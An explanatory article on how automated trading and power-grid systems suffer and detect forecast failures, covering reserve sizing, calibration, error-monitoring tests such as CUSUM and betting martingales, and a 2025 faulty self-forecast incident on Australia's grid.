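# Handling forecast failure in automated trading and power-grid systems

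## What is a forecast failure, and how does it become a costly decision?

Automated trading systems use computers to buy and sell financial assets. Electricity grids have to keep supply equal to demand at every moment, and computers do much of the scheduling. A trading system needs a forecast of where a price is heading, and a grid operator (the organisation that balances the network) needs forecasts of tomorrow's demand and wind. A fixed procedure, called a decision rule, then turns the forecast into an action, such as an order to buy or an instruction to a power station, often without anyone checking the forecast first.

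Forecasts are always somewhat wrong, and the people who design decision rules allow for this. Grid operators keep spare power stations ready, and traders limit the size of each bet. The size of these margins depends on how large they expect the errors to be. A *forecast failure* is a state in which the errors are larger than the decision rule was designed for, or of a different kind. The main problem is that the rule keeps running as designed, so its orders are still sized for the errors its designers expected.

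### From data to action

On the grid, a statistical model uses weather data and meter readings to forecast demand for each hour of the next day, and the operator schedules enough power stations to meet that demand. The operator also holds reserve, which is generating capacity kept ready to cover forecast errors and breakdowns. Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, describes the reserve decision as choosing two amounts for every period of the following day, one in case the system runs short and one in case it has too much. The operator chooses both in advance from estimates of the demand error, the wind error and the chance that a power station or line breaks down. On the day, the operator repeatedly calculates how much each station should produce, a process called dispatch. Dispatch mostly has to work with the reserve already arranged, so if demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve,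 the operator is left with emergency measures.

A trading chain has much the same links. Past prices go into a model, the model produces an expected return, and a rule converts that return into a position, the amount of the asset that the trader holds. The textbook rule trades expected profit against risk. *Basis Immunity* (2025) gives the standard objective: expected profit, minus γ/2 times the variance of profit, where γ sets how much risk the trader will bear. For a single asset with expected return μ and variance σ², the position that maximises it is

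position = μ / (γσ²)

With an expected return of 0.1% for the day, a forecast standard deviation (the typical size of a daily move) of 2%, and γ = 5, the position is 0.001 / (5 × 0.0004) = 0.5, or half the trader's capital. If the real standard deviation is 4%, the position should be only 0.125. The trader is then holding four times as much as they should, even if the expected return is accurate.

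Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MadEvolve*, built a complete chain of this sort for simulated Bitcoin trading, with one decision a minute. Their baseline model forecasts the next price move from three averages of recent returns. The trading rule subtracts a threshold for fees from the forecast, scales the remainder into a target position in dollars, and places one limit order (an offer to trade at a stated price or better) to move towards that target. If the predicted move is too small to cover the fees, the position stays the same. Such a system would act on sixty forecasts between hourly reviews by a person.

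Systems differ in how much of the chain from forecast to decision runs without a person. *From forecasts to decisions* (Strauss, 2025), a talk to a wind-energy workshop, follows one forecast through increasing degrees of automation. At first it is only a prediction that wind output will drop by 2.5 gigawatts between 22:45 and 01:00. Next, software recommends that the operator request 2.5 gigawatts of reserve. In the last version, the software requests the reserve itself, from particular gas plants. The forecast is the same throughout, but the last version removes the person who might have remembered that one of those plants was shut for maintenance.

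### Intervals, quantiles and calibration

A single-number forecast doesn't indicate how much error a decision rule should allow for, so forecasters add a statement of uncertainty. Most of what follows relies on five terms.

- A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the outcome at a stated rate: "peak demand will be between 29,180 and 30,820 megawatts (MW), with 90% probability."
- *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals: if 87 of 100 daily peaks land inside, coverage is 87% and the other 13 are misses.
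- *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen: of all the days with a stated 20% chance of high wind, about a fifth turn out windy.
- *Sharpness* is how narrow the stated range is: plus or minus 400 MW is sharper than plus or minus 800 MW, whether or not either is right.
- A *quantile* is the value that an outcome stays below with a stated probability: if the 99% quantile of the error is 1,163 MW, demand beats the forecast by more than that one time in 100.

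Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters should aim for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. Calibration comes first because anyone can sharpen a forecast by narrowing its range, but checking calibration requires outcomes. Calibration alone is not enough, since a forecaster who quotes the same long-run range every day may be well calibrated but of little help for decisions about tomorrow.

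### How much reserve to hold

Suppose a spare megawatt of reserve, held for an hour and not needed, wastes 10 (in any currency). A missing megawatt costs 990: say 1,000 in emergency measures, less the 10 that the operator saved by not holding it. Now add reserve one megawatt at a time. Let p be the probability that the error stays below the current level. The next megawatt then goes to waste with probability p and prevents a loss with probability 1 − p, so it is worth buying as long as 990 × (1 − p) is more than 10 × p. The two sides meet at

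p = 990 / (990 + 10) = 0.99

and the best reserve is the 99% quantile of the error. Economists know this as the newsvendor problem, after the newspaper seller who has to choose a stock before seeing the day's demand. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, shows that quantiles are the best single-number forecasts for a whole class of such costs, where being too low and being too high hurt differently. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, write the level as one minus the reserve cost over the shortfall cost, which here is 1 − 10/1,000, again 0.99.

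European grid law uses the same figure. It requires operators to hold enough balancing reserve to cover imbalances in each direction at least 99% of the time, based on historical records (EUR-Lex, the EU's law database).

To convert a quantile into megawatts, the operator needs a distribution of forecast errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 500 MW, the 99% quantile is 2.326 standard deviations above the average, so the reserve is 2.326 × 500, or about 1,163 MW. If the true standard deviation then doubles to 1,000 MW and nobody notices, the same reserve covers only 1.163 standard deviations, and the chance of a shortage rises from 1% to about 12%. Over a year of hourly decisions, that is about 1,070 hours of shortage instead of the planned 88.

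The probability of a shortage understates the damage because the shortages also get larger. The average number of missing megawatts per hour rises about 36-fold, from 1.7 to about 60. The table shows the average hourly cost, assuming that each megawatt held in reserve costs 10 and each missing megawatt costs 1,000.

| True standard deviation | Chance of shortage with 1,163 MW | Hourly cost with 1,163 MW | Hourly cost with the right reserve |
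|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | almost zero | 11,600 | 6,700 |
| 500 MW | 1% | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| 1,000 MW | 12% | 72,100 | 26,700 |

At these prices, overestimating the errors by a factor of two wastes about 5,000 an hour, while underestimating them by the same factor loses about 45,000. This is a fairly strong argument for caution when the size of the errors is uncertain, but only where shortages cost that much more than spare capacity.

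### Ordinary error and failure

A single hour in which demand exceeds the forecast by 1,300 MW, more than the reserve covers, is not a failure if the operator chose a reserve that would fall short one hour in 100. Five such hours in 100 are stronger evidence of a failure, since that would happen by chance about once in 300 tries if the hours were independent. But they usually aren't. In the data that Yao and colleagues studied, one model's errors at consecutive steps had correlations of 0.84 to 0.90, so bad hours come in runs. Proper alarm methods are needed to tell a bad run from a real change.

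Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, also distinguish failed forecasts from poor ones. They define failure as accuracy significantly below what the model's fit to past data, or its earlier record, would suggest. A forecast can be poor just because what it predicts is volatile, as returns are. Kvasiuk and colleagues note that traders regard a model as meaningful if it explains 1–3% of the variation in returns across assets. Such a model leaves nearly all of the variation unexplained, but its forecast hasn't failed as long as the trader sized the positions for a signal that weak.

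The average error can also shift while the spread stays the same. If the 500 MW errors begin to average plus 500 MW instead of zero, the chance of a shortage rises to about 9%, nearly as high as when the spread doubles. Losses can also come from buying too much reserve. When Yao and colleagues sized reserve for a computing cluster as if errors at successive hours were unrelated, they got 9.43 kilowatts of reserve and a shortage rate of 3.3%, against a target of 10%. Accounting for the observed dependence cut the reserve to 7.59 kilowatts and the cost by 10.6%.

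### Four causes

Faulty input data is the most mundane cause of forecast failure. A sensor may stick, a feed may arrive late, or two systems may keep different clocks. Yao and colleagues found that the power readings in their data used local time while the job scheduler used universal time, so the two were five hours apart until mid-March and four hours apart afterward. They caught the gap by matching the start and end of each job. A live forecaster that missed it would have paired power readings with scheduler data from the wrong hours. When the data is at fault, the model itself may be fine, and repairing the feed can end the failure.

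Distribution shift is a change in the process that generates the data, after which past errors are no longer representative of future ones. On the same cluster, for example, the average number of processors in use rose from about 250 to about 350 in mid-May 2021. One forecasting model had been trained mostly on data from the quieter months, and when Yao and colleagues tested it that August and September, its 90% intervals for the day ahead contained only 63.4% of outcomes. A neural network with the latest 24 hours of data as input reached 87.6% over the same weeks. This suggests that a shift produces a failure when the forecaster can't take in the new conditions.

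A shift in long-run averages can matter far more than other shifts. Clements and Hendry simulated an economy of two variables and changed every coefficient by 30 to 100 standard deviations of the error, while keeping the long-run averages fixed. The data looked almost the same as before. Moving only the averages, by three standard deviations, produced an obvious break. Their explanation is that most forecasting models pull back towards an average learned from the past, so if the real average has moved, they keep missing in the same direction.

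An extreme event outside past experience is different, since the process may return to normal afterwards. Strauss's example is a drop in wind larger than any in the training data. A normal distribution can badly underestimate how often such events occur. Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* that real forecast errors are often lopsided and heavy-tailed (very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution), especially in extreme weather. The difference is small at the 99% level but becomes very large further into the tail. If the standard deviation is 500 MW, a normal distribution puts the chance of an error above 2,500 MW at about one in 3.5 million. The heavy-tailed distribution that Clements and Hendry use for comparison (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), rescaled to the same standard deviation,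 puts it at about one in 600. For hourly forecasts, an error that large would occur about once in 400 years under the normal distribution and about once a month under the heavy-tailed one.

Finally, acting on a forecast can change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this ruined economic forecasting, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it described. He was probably too pessimistic, since Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, argued in 1954 that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes. Trading systems still face the problem daily. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of stock-price predictions, which influence trades and therefore the prices themselves. Kvasiuk and colleagues built the effect into their simulation as a cost that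 grows faster than the trades. Doubling every trade doubles the profit before that cost but multiplies the cost by about 2.8. On a grid, a forecast of shortage can instead prevent the shortage by prompting more stations to start, and the useful warning is then recorded as an error.

### From a failure to a large loss

The same forecast failure can cost much more in some circumstances than in others. If many traders use the same forecast, or similar ones, they try to sell at the same time and push the price against themselves. Borrowing multiplies the loss. A fund that holds 800 of assets on 100 of its own capital loses 8% of that capital for every 1% the assets fall, and has nothing left after a fall of 12.5%. Mistakes also pile up when feedback is late. Nobody can score a day-ahead forecast until the day is over, and a company that buys houses to resell may wait months to learn what they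 were worth. Two forecasts can also fail together. Pinson and Costilla-Enriquez et al. both assume that demand and wind errors are independent when they combine them, and Costilla-Enriquez et al. found correlations close to zero in their New York data. Independent errors of 400 and 300 MW combine to 500 MW. If a storm makes them move together, so that demand exceeds its forecast just as wind falls short, they combine to 700 MW, and the chance of exhausting the 1,163 MW reserve is about 5% instead of 1%. This can happen on a few critical days even if the correlation over the whole record is near zero.

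There are three broad responses to a forecast failure. One is to detect it by monitoring the forecast errors and raising an alarm. Raising the alarm sooner shortens the detection delay, the time between the start of the failure and the alarm, but usually causes more false alarms, which are alarms raised while the forecasts are still as good as assumed. Another is to rely less on the forecast, either by giving it a trust weight between 0 and 1 or by switching to a fallback, which can be a simpler forecast, a rule or a person. A trader with a trust weight of 0.5 would cut the position in the earlier example from half the capital to a quarter. The third is to send a confidence signal with each forecast, a figure that indicates how far the next system or person should rely on it. If the forecaster in the reserve example had sent a standard deviation of 1,000 MW instead of 500 MW, the same decision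 rule would have led to a purchase of 2,326 MW, and the average cost would have been 26,700 an hour instead of 72,100.

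## How can a running system tell that its forecasts have failed?

A running system can look for forecast failures by checking the data going into the model, which takes seconds and doesn't require knowing the outcome. It can also compare past forecasts with what happened, which gives much better evidence, but only later. Each method misses failures that the other can catch, so most systems need both.

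### Checks that need no outcome

Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand from temperatures, recent meter readings and the calendar. Five checks can run before anyone acts on the forecast. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Check | Example of an alarm | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A temperature outside −40 to 50°C | Plausible wrong values, such as a sensor that reads 3°C too high |
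| Frozen value | The same meter reading, to the last digit, for six hours | Slow drift, or a feed that repeats the whole of yesterday |
| Missing data | Fewer than 95% of meters reporting | Wrong data that arrives on time, and gaps that another program has already filled in |
| Second forecast | More than 3,000 MW between the forecast and demand at the same hour last week | Faults and shifts that affect both forecasts alike |
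| Unlike the training data | Heat and humidity in a combination far from anything on record | A changed relation between familiar inputs and the outcome |

The first three checks take little enough computation to run on every value, but they need exceptions. For example, a wind farm's output stays at exactly zero in calm weather, so a simple frozen-value check will raise a false alarm on every still night. None of the three would have caught the clock fault on the computing cluster that Yao and colleagues studied, because every reading was genuine and within range but belonged to a different hour.

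Outcome readings need the same checks, because error monitoring depends on them. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) froze a block of the outcome readings that their system used to correct its forecasts. On four of their five data streams, the squared error of the version with a statistical alarm rose by between 1.7 and 14.2 times its normal value. The error of the same correction method without the alarm rose by at most 1.8 times.

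A second forecast should be as simple and as separate from the first as possible. Last week's demand at the same hour works well because it doesn't use the weather feed. If the two forecasts disagree, the check doesn't show which one is wrong, though on the first day of a heatwave it is probably the simple one.

The last check reduces a whole set of inputs to one number that measures how unusual they are. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) used a common version, which compresses the inputs into five combined variables, rebuilds the originals from those five, and raises an alarm if the rebuilding error is more than three standard deviations above its usual average. In a simulation with health data, the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but the monitor never raised an alarm. This kind of check can also miss a forecast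 failure on a grid. In spring 2020 the pandemic cut demand even on ordinary weekdays in ordinary weather, so a check on weather and calendar inputs would have found little unusual.

### Harmless shifts

Inputs can also change without making the forecasts worse. After a mild winter, the temperatures may look unlike the training data even though mild days are the easiest to forecast. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) explains why inputs alone can't show whether a shift is harmful. The loss of accuracy depends on how much of the new data falls where the model makes mistakes, and outcomes are needed to find out where that is.

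That paper also tested a partial remedy, raising an alarm only if a second test, based on the model's own confidence, agreed with the input test. On harmless shifts, the average share of cases that correctly raised no alarm rose from 0.50 to 0.83. On credit-default data it rose from 0 to 0.62, but on bank-marketing data it stayed at 0.23 because the model's confidence collapsed even though its accuracy had not. The remedy can also be dangerous, since an overconfident model would suppress true alarms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead measures disagreement between plausible versions of the model, and proves that this separates harmful from harmless shifts under certain assumptions. Those assumptions are hard to verify in a live system, so an input alarm is probably best treated as a reason to examine the errors more closely.

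### Adding up the errors

Even good forecasts produce some large errors, so an error monitor has to collect evidence over many forecasts. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces it to a 1954 paper by Page on quality control and notes that machine-learning researchers usually call it the Page-Hinkley test.

First divide each error by the standard deviation that the decision rule assumes. The result is z, so an error of +700 MW against an assumed 500 MW gives z = 1.4. Then keep a running total:

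S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and raise an alarm when S_t goes above h. The allowance k is what an error has to exceed before it counts as evidence. With k = 0.5, errors of +700, −100 and +900 MW take the total from 0 to 0.9, then 0.2, then 1.5.

While the forecasts are good, z averages zero, so the total loses 0.5 per forecast on average and keeps falling back to zero. If the errors start to average +500 MW, z averages 1 and the total gains 0.5 per forecast. With h = 5, an alarm should take about 5 / 0.5 = 10 forecasts. SAS, a statistical software company, publishes a table of exact averages, some of which appear below. Shifts are in standard deviations, so 500 MW is a shift of 1.

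| h (with k = 0.5) | Forecasts between false alarms | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

For hourly forecasts, h = 5 gives a false alarm about every 39 days if the monitor tracks errors in only one direction. To also catch demand below the forecast, an operator runs a second total on −z, which makes false alarms about twice as frequent, at one every 465 forecasts. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the shift the operator most wants to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. To detect a change in spread, the monitor can add up squared errors instead, with different values of k and h.

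CUSUM needs a good estimate of what a normal error looks like. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which only compares the recent past with the older past. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, such as absolute errors, and tries splitting it in two at many points. According to scikit-multiflow's *ADWIN* documentation, it raises an alarm and drops the older data if the averages on the two sides differ by more than a threshold. For example, if errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation doubles from 500 to 1,000 MW, the average absolute error rises from about 400 to 800 MW. Users don't have to guess in advance how quickly the change will come, and Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

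Results in practice can be much weaker. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) planted changes in data streams and counted how many each detector caught. ADWIN caught between 40% and 55% of abrupt changes on average, depending on the kind of change, but only 10% to 34% of gradual ones. CUSUM did worse on both. On a standard electricity data stream, ADWIN's F1 score (which combines missed changes and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) ranged from 0.19 to 0.68 depending on which prediction model it monitored. The prediction models were all classifiers, which predict categories. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a paper on forecasting computer workloads, notes that most detectors target classification and that researchers have done little to test them on numerical series, the kind of data that grid operators and traders forecast.

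### Betting against the forecaster

Many organisations check accuracy on a fixed schedule. Australia's grid has a weekly accuracy test, and bank supervisors count the days on which losses exceed a risk model's limit. Checking more often can detect a failure sooner, but the false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test applies to a single check. If an operator runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week for a year, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%.

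Betting tests avoid this problem. Suppose a forecaster claims that 10% of outcomes miss their prediction intervals. A sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and bets, at odds that are fair if the claim is true, that the real miss rate is 30%. After each forecast the stake changes as follows:

- after a miss, multiply it by 0.30 / 0.10 = 3;
- after a hit, multiply it by 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78.

Suppose a forecaster claims to miss 10% of the time, and a sceptic bets against that claim with a stake of 1, which is multiplied by 3 after each miss and by 0.78 after each hit. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1, so the sceptic can't expect to make money. A large stake is therefore evidence against the claim. If the alarm is set to go off when the stake reaches 20, three misses in a row will trigger it (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), and so will three misses in four forecasts (27 × 0.78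 ≈ 21).

The average delay can be estimated from the log of the stake. If the true miss rate is 30%, the log grows on average by 0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln 0.78 = 0.154 per forecast, so it takes about 3.0 / 0.154, or 20, forecasts to reach ln 20 = 3.0. The real average is nearer 22, because the last miss usually carries the stake some way past 20.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance of a false alarm. If the claim is true, the probability that the stake *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone checks. This is because the bets are fair. If 1,000 sceptics each start with 1 and stop on reaching 20, they hold at most 1,000 between them on average, which is enough for only 50 of them to hold 20 each.

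The guarantee requires every forecast to have at most a 10% chance of a miss, whatever happened before it; an average of 10% is not enough. The test can also fail to detect worsening forecasts if their intervals widen automatically after misses, because the wider intervals can keep the miss rate near 10%. A monitor should therefore track interval width as well.

### Restarting the bet

A long run of good forecasts makes this test slow. If 10 of the first 100 outcomes miss, exactly as claimed, the stake shrinks to about 0.00001. If the miss rate then rises to 30%, the stake needs about 95 more forecasts to reach 20, because it must first recover from that loss. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the standard test of this family can have a delay proportional to the length of the good period. The paper's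 solution is to start a new bet at every forecast and combine all the bets. In simulations with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, this cut the typical delay about 350-fold when the change came at the latest point tested.

A simpler approach is to top the stake up to 1 whenever it falls below. CUSUM already does this. For normal errors, z − 0.5 is the logarithm of the payoff from betting on a shift of one standard deviation, so S_t is the logarithm of a topped-up stake, and h = 5 corresponds to a stake of about 148. But the top-ups add money that the bets did not win, so Ville's limit no longer holds and a false alarm is certain eventually. The theory then guarantees only that false alarms come at least 148 forecasts apart on average (the actual figure, from the SAS table, is 931). Bhattacharyya and Ramdas can keep the lifetime limit of 5% by giving later bets smaller and smaller weights,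 so that the total money put in stays fixed.

Counting hits and misses also throws information away. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, bet on ranks instead. They keep a fixed sample of values from a good period and find where each new value ranks among them. Nine old values leave ten slots, and the first new value is equally likely to land in any of them if nothing has changed. The slots are not equally wide, though, so a slot that has caught one value is more likely to catch the next. With n old values, the chance that new value number t lands in a given slot is

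(1 + earlier landings in that slot) / (n + t)

If the first value lands in the top slot, the second has a 2/11 chance of landing there too. A test that used 1/10 every time would overstate the evidence. Because the old sample stays fixed, values from after the change can't enter it and begin to look normal.

Kuang and Xia built one bet to detect shifts up or down, another to detect changes in spread, and a portfolio that splits its stake between them. In simulations of upward shifts, with 1,000 old values for comparison, the first bet reached an 80% chance of detection with 10% to 23% fewer observations than the closest earlier method. When they increased the standard deviation by half and left the mean alone, the first bet and the earlier methods rarely detected the change within 1,000 observations, while the spread bet and the portfolio detected it nearly every time. They also monitored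 an image classifier on corrupted pictures, with only 20 clean images for comparison. The first bet reached an 80% chance of detection after 28 pictures, while a standard betting test took 176.

They also prove a limit, which is probably the more useful result for anyone with a short record of normal errors. With 20 old values and a shift of half a standard deviation, no test that controls false alarms at 5% for every possible distribution can have more than a 72% chance of ever detecting the shift. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the missing information is about the past. The tests assume independent observations, and none of the experiments used energy or financial series.

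### What a rarer false alarm costs

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give the best possible rate of exchange between delay and false alarms when false alarms are very rare:

delay ≈ ln(average number of forecasts between false alarms) / D

Here D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per forecast after the change, measured as the growth in the log of the best possible bet. For a shift of one standard deviation in normal errors, D is 0.5. For h = 5 the formula gives ln 931 / 0.5 = 13.7 forecasts, which is more than CUSUM's actual 10.4, so the formula's result is not a strict minimum at ordinary settings. But the formula closely predicts how much raising h adds to the delay. Going from h = 5 to h = 6 multiplies the false-alarm interval by 2.74, which should add ln 2.74 / 0.5 = 2.02 forecasts to the delay, and in the table it adds 1.99.

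Reducing false alarms from one a month to one a year therefore adds only about five forecasts to the delay in detecting a large shift. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, D is about 0.03 and the same reduction adds about 80 forecasts.

Recording only whether each outcome fell inside the forecast interval lowers D. If the errors shift by one standard deviation, the miss rate of a 90% interval rises from 10% to about 26%. That gives a D of 0.11, a loss of nearly four-fifths of the evidence. It is usually better to monitor the errors themselves if they are available.

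The reserve example can help in choosing h. Suppose an alarm leads the operator to hold an extra 500 MW for a day. If the alarm is false, this wastes about 80,000. If the errors have shifted by 500 MW, each hour without the extra reserve costs about 15,000. Raising h from 5 to 6 avoids about six false alarms a year, which saves roughly 480,000. It also delays the detection of each real failure by two hours, which costs 30,000. The higher setting is therefore better unless such failures happen more than about 16 times a year.

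### Errors that come in runs

These figures all apply only to independent errors. When errors come in runs, as they did in the data of Yao and colleagues, a few hours of bad luck can look like a shift. The usual remedy is to predict each error from the previous ones and monitor only the unpredictable part. This restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection. With a simple correlation of 0.85 between successive errors, each forecast provides about a twelfth as much evidence as it would if errors were independent, because (1 + 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 12.

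The study by Han and Qu shows that a betting test can go badly wrong when its assumption fails. They attached one to a system that corrects the forecasts of three large pretrained models while it runs, and replayed five real data streams, including electricity use, traffic and weather. They tried three versions of the monitor with three random seeds each, for 135 runs in total. At a 5% false-alarm limit, about seven runs should have raised an alarm if the test's assumption had held. All 135 did, half of them within about 460 steps. The main version raised between 36 and 56 alarms per run on the electricity stream.

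Some of these alarms may have been right, since real streams do change. But when Han and Qu ran the whole system on artificial data with no change in it, it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The same test raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs when they gave it independent scores, so the mathematics was sound and the problem was that the system's scores were not independent. The system was learning from the same errors that the test monitored, and consecutive 96-step outcomes shared 95 of their values. The alarms also did damage, because each one made the system adjust faster. On the weather stream with one of the models, this raised the error at the worst moment to 12 times what it would have been without the monitor.

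*Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) introduces a detector for persistent errors and tests it on two American grids. The detector predicts each day's average error from earlier ones, looks for a lasting shift in the remainder, and should average at least five years between false alarms. On PJM's mid-Atlantic grid, it raised an alarm on 5 April 2020, dated the pandemic's fall in demand to 9 March, and estimated the fall at 3.89 gigawatts, about 4% of average demand. In New England it raised 11 alarms in nine years, and 8 matched documented events, mostly storms. The three unmatched alarms are roughly what one would expect from that false-alarm rate.

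The alarm still took 27 days, and Nikseresht's theory explains why detection can be so slow. For a shift equal to the typical size of the unpredictable part, the expected delay is 16 days if errors have no long memory, 67 days with a moderate memory, and 350 days with a stronger one. A forecaster that learns from its recent errors gradually absorbs the shift, leaving less to detect. This also reduces the harm that detection could prevent. The average forecast error on PJM data was 2.13% with the detector and 2.12% without it, so the alarms were mainly useful for showing operators when and by how much demand had shifted. Ignoring the memory is worse, though, because it makes false alarms much more frequent. In simulations with the stronger memory, a detector that ignored it raised a false alarm after 75 days on average, while the corrected detector went more than 1,800 days at the same threshold.

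Multiplying the bets together is no longer valid when forecasts overlap, as when a forecast of inflation 12 months ahead shares 11 months with the next one. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) corrects for this by running 12 separate bets, each on every twelfth forecast, and averaging the highest stakes they have reached. The correction raises the alarm level for a 5% limit from 20 to about 135. In betting tests of forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, simple models mostly passed. A more elaborate family of models was overconfident and failed mainly during the financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. Tests on the whole record often missed such episodes, partly because forecasts that are too low in one period can cancel out forecasts that are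 too high in another.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Error monitoring can't detect a failure until the outcomes of the failed forecasts are known. Suppose a company forecasts resale prices 90 days ahead, once a day, and starting today its forecasts are off by one standard deviation. The first bad score arrives in 90 days, and CUSUM then needs about 10 more days to raise an alarm. By then, the company has been buying on failed forecasts for about 100 days. A more sensitive detector could raise the alarm a few days sooner, but it would still have to wait 90 days for the first bad score.

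*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* measured this effect with a detector that raised an alarm when precision fell by more than 5%. When outcomes arrived immediately, the detector raised the alarm soon after the decline began. When they arrived a week late, the alarm came several steps later. When they arrived a month late, there was no alarm during the simulation, which covered only about 33 days.

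If all outcomes arrive equally late, the measured accuracy is only out of date. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes a worse case, in which the forecast determines which outcomes can be observed. A lender sees whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans, so it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Its measured errors may look normal even though its forecasts for rejected applicants have failed.

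Shorter-range forecasts can help reveal failures sooner. If the company also forecasts prices one week ahead with the same model and data, it can start measuring those forecasts' errors after seven days. These errors may well be the first sign of a fault in the shared data, but they may not reveal a slow change that only matters over three months.

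## Why did a faulty forecast feed disturb Australia's grid in August 2025?

On 19 August 2025, a company that supplies forecasts to Australian wind and solar farms updated its software, and the update set the forecasts for 34 generating units to zero. Most of the units kept producing, but the computers that schedule the grid left their power out of the calculation. Supply therefore exceeded demand by about 1,550 MW, according to the market operator's notice quoted by McArdle (2025) in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*. The mainland grid's frequency then stayed above its normal band for 19 minutes. The operator's existing formal rule for deciding which forecasts to trust worked week by week, but the fault lasted half an hour.

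### How a farm's forecast enters dispatch

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs dispatch every five minutes. Each time, it needs a forecast of how much each wind farm and large solar farm could produce at the end of the next five minutes. AEMO makes its own forecasts from weather models, live meter readings and the number of working turbines or inverters. Since 2019, farms have also been able to send "self-forecasts", which AEMO uses in dispatch once it has approved them.

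AEMO hoped that self-forecasts would have smaller errors. The farms have a more direct incentive to use them, according to WattClarity, a website that analyses the Australian market. Generators help pay for regulation, the continual small adjustments that hold frequency steady, and some farms use self-forecasts to cut their share of that cost to zero or close to it.

The farm or its vendor submits a single number in megawatts over the internet. Under the current rules in AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023), the number must arrive at least 10 seconds before the interval starts and lie between zero and the farm's registered capacity. AEMO's *Participant Forecasting FAQ* (2023) confirms that the number carries no quality flag, so a zero caused by broken software looks the same as a zero caused by a lack of wind.

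The dispatch engine treats the forecast as the most that the farm can produce, sets the farm's target no higher than that, and schedules other power stations to meet the rest of demand. Unless AEMO has capped the farm's output for that interval, the farm may produce whatever the weather allows, even if its target is lower. A false forecast of zero therefore makes the engine schedule other stations as if the farm will produce nothing, while an uncapped farm may keep generating.

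### AEMO's test for self-forecasts

AEMO's rule amounts to a trust weight of either 1 or 0 for each farm. A new self-forecast starts at 0, which AEMO calls "suppressed", and AEMO's own forecast stays in use. To get approval, the self-forecast has to meet three conditions over at least eight weeks:

- It arrived on time for at least 95% of dispatch intervals.
- At least 60% of intervals are assessable, meaning that AEMO can compare the forecast with what the farm could really have produced.
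- Its errors are no larger than those of AEMO's forecast on two measures, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE).

For n intervals, the two measures are

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |forecast − actual|

RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ (forecast − actual)²]

RMSE squares each error, so it gives more weight to large ones. Errors of 1, 1 and 10 MW have an MAE of 4 MW but an RMSE of 5.8 MW. If the self-forecast fails, AEMO adds a week to the period and tries again, up to 16 weeks. After that, the period rolls forward.

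Once the self-forecast is in use, AEMO repeats the comparison every Tuesday over the previous one, four and eight weeks. The self-forecast must match or beat AEMO's on both measures in at least one of the three periods. If it fails in all three, AEMO suppresses it until the first Tuesday it passes in one. If no period has enough assessable intervals, the self-forecast's status stays the same.

That last provision leaves a gap. If a farm's target was below its forecast, for instance because of network congestion, its output doesn't show what it could have produced, so the interval doesn't count unless the farm also sends AEMO a live estimate of its possible output. Intervals for which the farm has withdrawn its own forecast don't count either. WattClarity (2025) describes a farm that withdrew its forecast whenever AEMO capped its output, which left only 53% of one week's intervals assessable.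 There was no sign that the farm was trying to escape the test, but one that did this every week could keep a poor forecast in use indefinitely.

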